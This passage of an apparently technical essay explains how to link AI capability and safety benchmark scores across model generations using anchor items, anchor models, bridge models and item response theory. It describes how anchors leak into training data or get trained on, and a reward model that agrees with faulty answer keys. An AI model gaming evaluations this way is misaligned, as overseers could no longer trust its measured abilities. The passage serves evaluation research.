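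However, the method needs many reference models. On those six datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100, although 25 were enough on another suite. System cards usually compare far fewer models. Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding datasets in random order, so they did not test whether anchors still work for later generations of models.

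Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their system chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. To estimate item parameters for large benchmarks, they used shared-model linking, in which they divided the items into subsets, analysed each separately and aligned the results through the models that had answered all the subsets.

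They then estimated item parameters for ARC, a set of science questions, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, and used them to test 322 later models. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126 units for the later models, compared with 0.084 for models held out at random. The error in predicted scores was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2. Much of the 4.4-point error comes from asking only a few questions, but it is still larger than many differences between successive releases.

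In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built anchor sets for four safety categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. They had nine openly available models answer each item 40 times and fitted a separate Rasch scale for each category. Leaving any one model out of the fitting changed that model's estimated ability by at most 0.08 units.

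The abilities of new models were harder to estimate. Across 20 combinations of model and category, covering five models from other families, the new model's ability fell outside the range of the original nine in seven. On refusing harmful requests, the strongest of the nine had an ability of 1.05, while Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability was 4.91 on a short adaptive test and 3.60 on the full anchor set. For an item with a difficulty of 3.6, those estimates imply pass rates of 79% and 50%. The researchers then generated new items near the model's level and had the original nine answer them, which lowered the estimate to 3.28. A developer using old anchors for a much stronger release can expect similar uncertainty.

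### Joining whole benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as if it were one large item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Two models don't need a benchmark in common if other models connect them, so a withdrawn model can keep its place through its old scores. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

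The estimated capabilities match METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithms. But a single score can't show how developers' models differ in their strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. A release that improves mainly at coding will therefore gain more or less on the index depending on how many coding benchmarks it was tested on.

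The method also can't remove setup effects from the scores it uses, and the external results generally come from different scaffolds. Settings can matter even on a multiple-choice test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55%, a gap Epoch AI believes was caused by different settings. If an index used the higher score for one model and its own runs for another, part of that gap would appear as a difference in capability.

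### Choosing an anchor model

Some tests use a fixed anchor model instead of anchor items. A grader compares each tested model's answers with the anchor's, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts. They compared each anchor's ranking with one based on comparisons between every pair of models.

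With DeepSeek-v3 as the grader, the rank correlation was 0.96 when the anchor was the mid-level Gemma 3 27B and 0.82 when it was o3, the best model in the set. Agreement with human rankings ranged from 0.58 for the best anchor to 0.32 for o3. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 prompts, those prompts could not distinguish the others. With o3 as the anchor, it would take about 1,370 prompts to detect a small advantage, in which one model wins 55% of the informative prompts. The weakest models also made poor anchors.

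This is a problem for a long series because a mid-level anchor becomes weak as models improve, and new releases start to beat it on nearly every prompt. The evaluator then has to choose another anchor and compare both anchors with some of the same models to connect the old scores to the new ones.

### When anchor items stop working

Anchor items have to stay unchanged for years, which gives them time to leak into training data. A developer that knows which items are anchors can also train its models to do well on them. Suppose, in the five-item example, that the newer models had trained on the shared items, making those items one unit easier for them. The estimated shift would be 2.5 units instead of 1.5, and linking would place every new model one unit too high, including any that had not trained on the items.

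Wrong answer keys can help reveal whether a model has learned a benchmark's answers. A capable model should disagree with a plainly wrong key unless it has learned that key. Land and Bikel looked for faulty keys in seven benchmarks by finding items on which stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. Most reward models, which score other models' answers, agreed with the faulty keys about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B did so 78% of the time. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. We can't tell which from its answers alone. Items with faulty keys also make bad anchors for linking scores, because they make improvement look like decline.

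Anchors can also become too easy. An answer gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of passing the item and a is the item's discrimination. For the same a, an item that a model passes 97% of the time gives about a ninth as much information as one it passes half the time. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of the four refusal datasets in the public suite HELM Safety. Anchors from those datasets might still link weak models, but not current leaders.

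The relative difficulty of items can also differ between model families. On the fourth dataset, HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability and found that one company's models passed 13 of the 398 items more often than the other's. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests within longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text, only one such item remained. The first result may have arisen because the overall score mixed different behaviours, but the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers. The study had 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, too few to distinguish these explanations.

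An evaluator can check for items that have shifted before using them as anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) runs this check on translated prompts by testing statistically whether each prompt's parameters differ between English and another language. The same test could compare developers or generations of models, though it needs enough models in each group. Removing every shifted anchor can introduce error if the items became easier because the models improved at what the items measure.

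### One scale for coding, several for behaviour

Linking scores through a single ability measure per model assumes that a model's standing on the anchor items predicts its standing on the new ones. This is a reasonable approximation for general capability. In the index by Ho and colleagues, one number per model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

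That assumption holds less well for safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and used 134 of the models to look for common abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which the paper called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77. If a developer linked an old refusal test to a new suite containing both kinds of request, a model that had only become stricter could appear safer or less safe depending on the mix.

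Even a single benchmark can measure more than one behaviour. Stewart and colleagues found that using a separate ability for each of HarmBench's three kinds of request predicted held-out results better than using one ability for all of them. This remained true after they removed the copyright items, which may depend partly on what a model has memorised.

Obedience to users' intent may also fit a single scale poorly. None of the eight benchmarks used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tests whether an agent stays within its user's request during a long task. In the invoice scenario, an agent too weak to find the folder passes by default. The chance of passing can therefore fall as capability rises, even if the agents are equally careful, then rise again once an agent is capable enough to recognise the risk. The formula cannot fit this pattern because it allows only a steady rise or a steady fall.

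Estimating several abilities at once is one alternative, but it takes more data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two and three abilities to 15 small benchmarks, and 28 of the 30 fits failed to reach a stable solution by the usual convergence measure. Keeping a separate scale for each behaviour, as Wang and colleagues do, is simpler and shows which trend each anchor set supports.

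### What linking cannot recover

If the scaffold changed along with the items, shared items can't separate its effect from a change in the model. Let k be the amount that the new scaffold adds to a model's effective ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + k − b)))

The shared items fix b, but results from the new scaffold determine only θ + k, the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's contribution. In the five-item example, the new model's estimated ability was 2.0, compared with 0.5 for the withdrawn one. If the new scaffold contributed 0.8 units, the new model's own ability would be 1.2 and its lead 0.7 units instead of 1.5. The predicted scores are the same whether the scaffold contributed 0.8 units or nothing, so adding more shared items would not separate the two cases.

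Measuring k requires a bridge model that runs in both scaffolds. Because k can differ between models, several bridge models are better than one, and they should be similar to the withdrawn model. METR's stitched trend since 2019 had no such bridge model for its three earliest models.

Models with downloadable weights make the most dependable bridges, since a model behind an online service may change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by comparing answers to 500 selected items with earlier answers, so a similar check could catch many substitutions. Even good bridges become outdated, so a long series needs a chain of them. If each link has an independent error of 0.1 units, nine links have a combined error of about 0.3.

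A new grader distorts the results in another way, because its errors limit the range of observed pass rates. If a grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly fails 1% of correct ones, observed pass rates can range only from 20% to 99%. If it catches 90% and wrongly fails 3%, they range from 10% to 97%. Switching between two such graders moves easy and hard items by different amounts, so shifting the whole scale can't correct for it. Human-labelled anchors can help estimate both graders' error rates, and the new grader can rescore the old model from stored transcripts. If the developer has kept neither anchors nor transcripts and can no longer run the old model or the old grader, nobody can tell from the shared items how much of the difference came from the grader.
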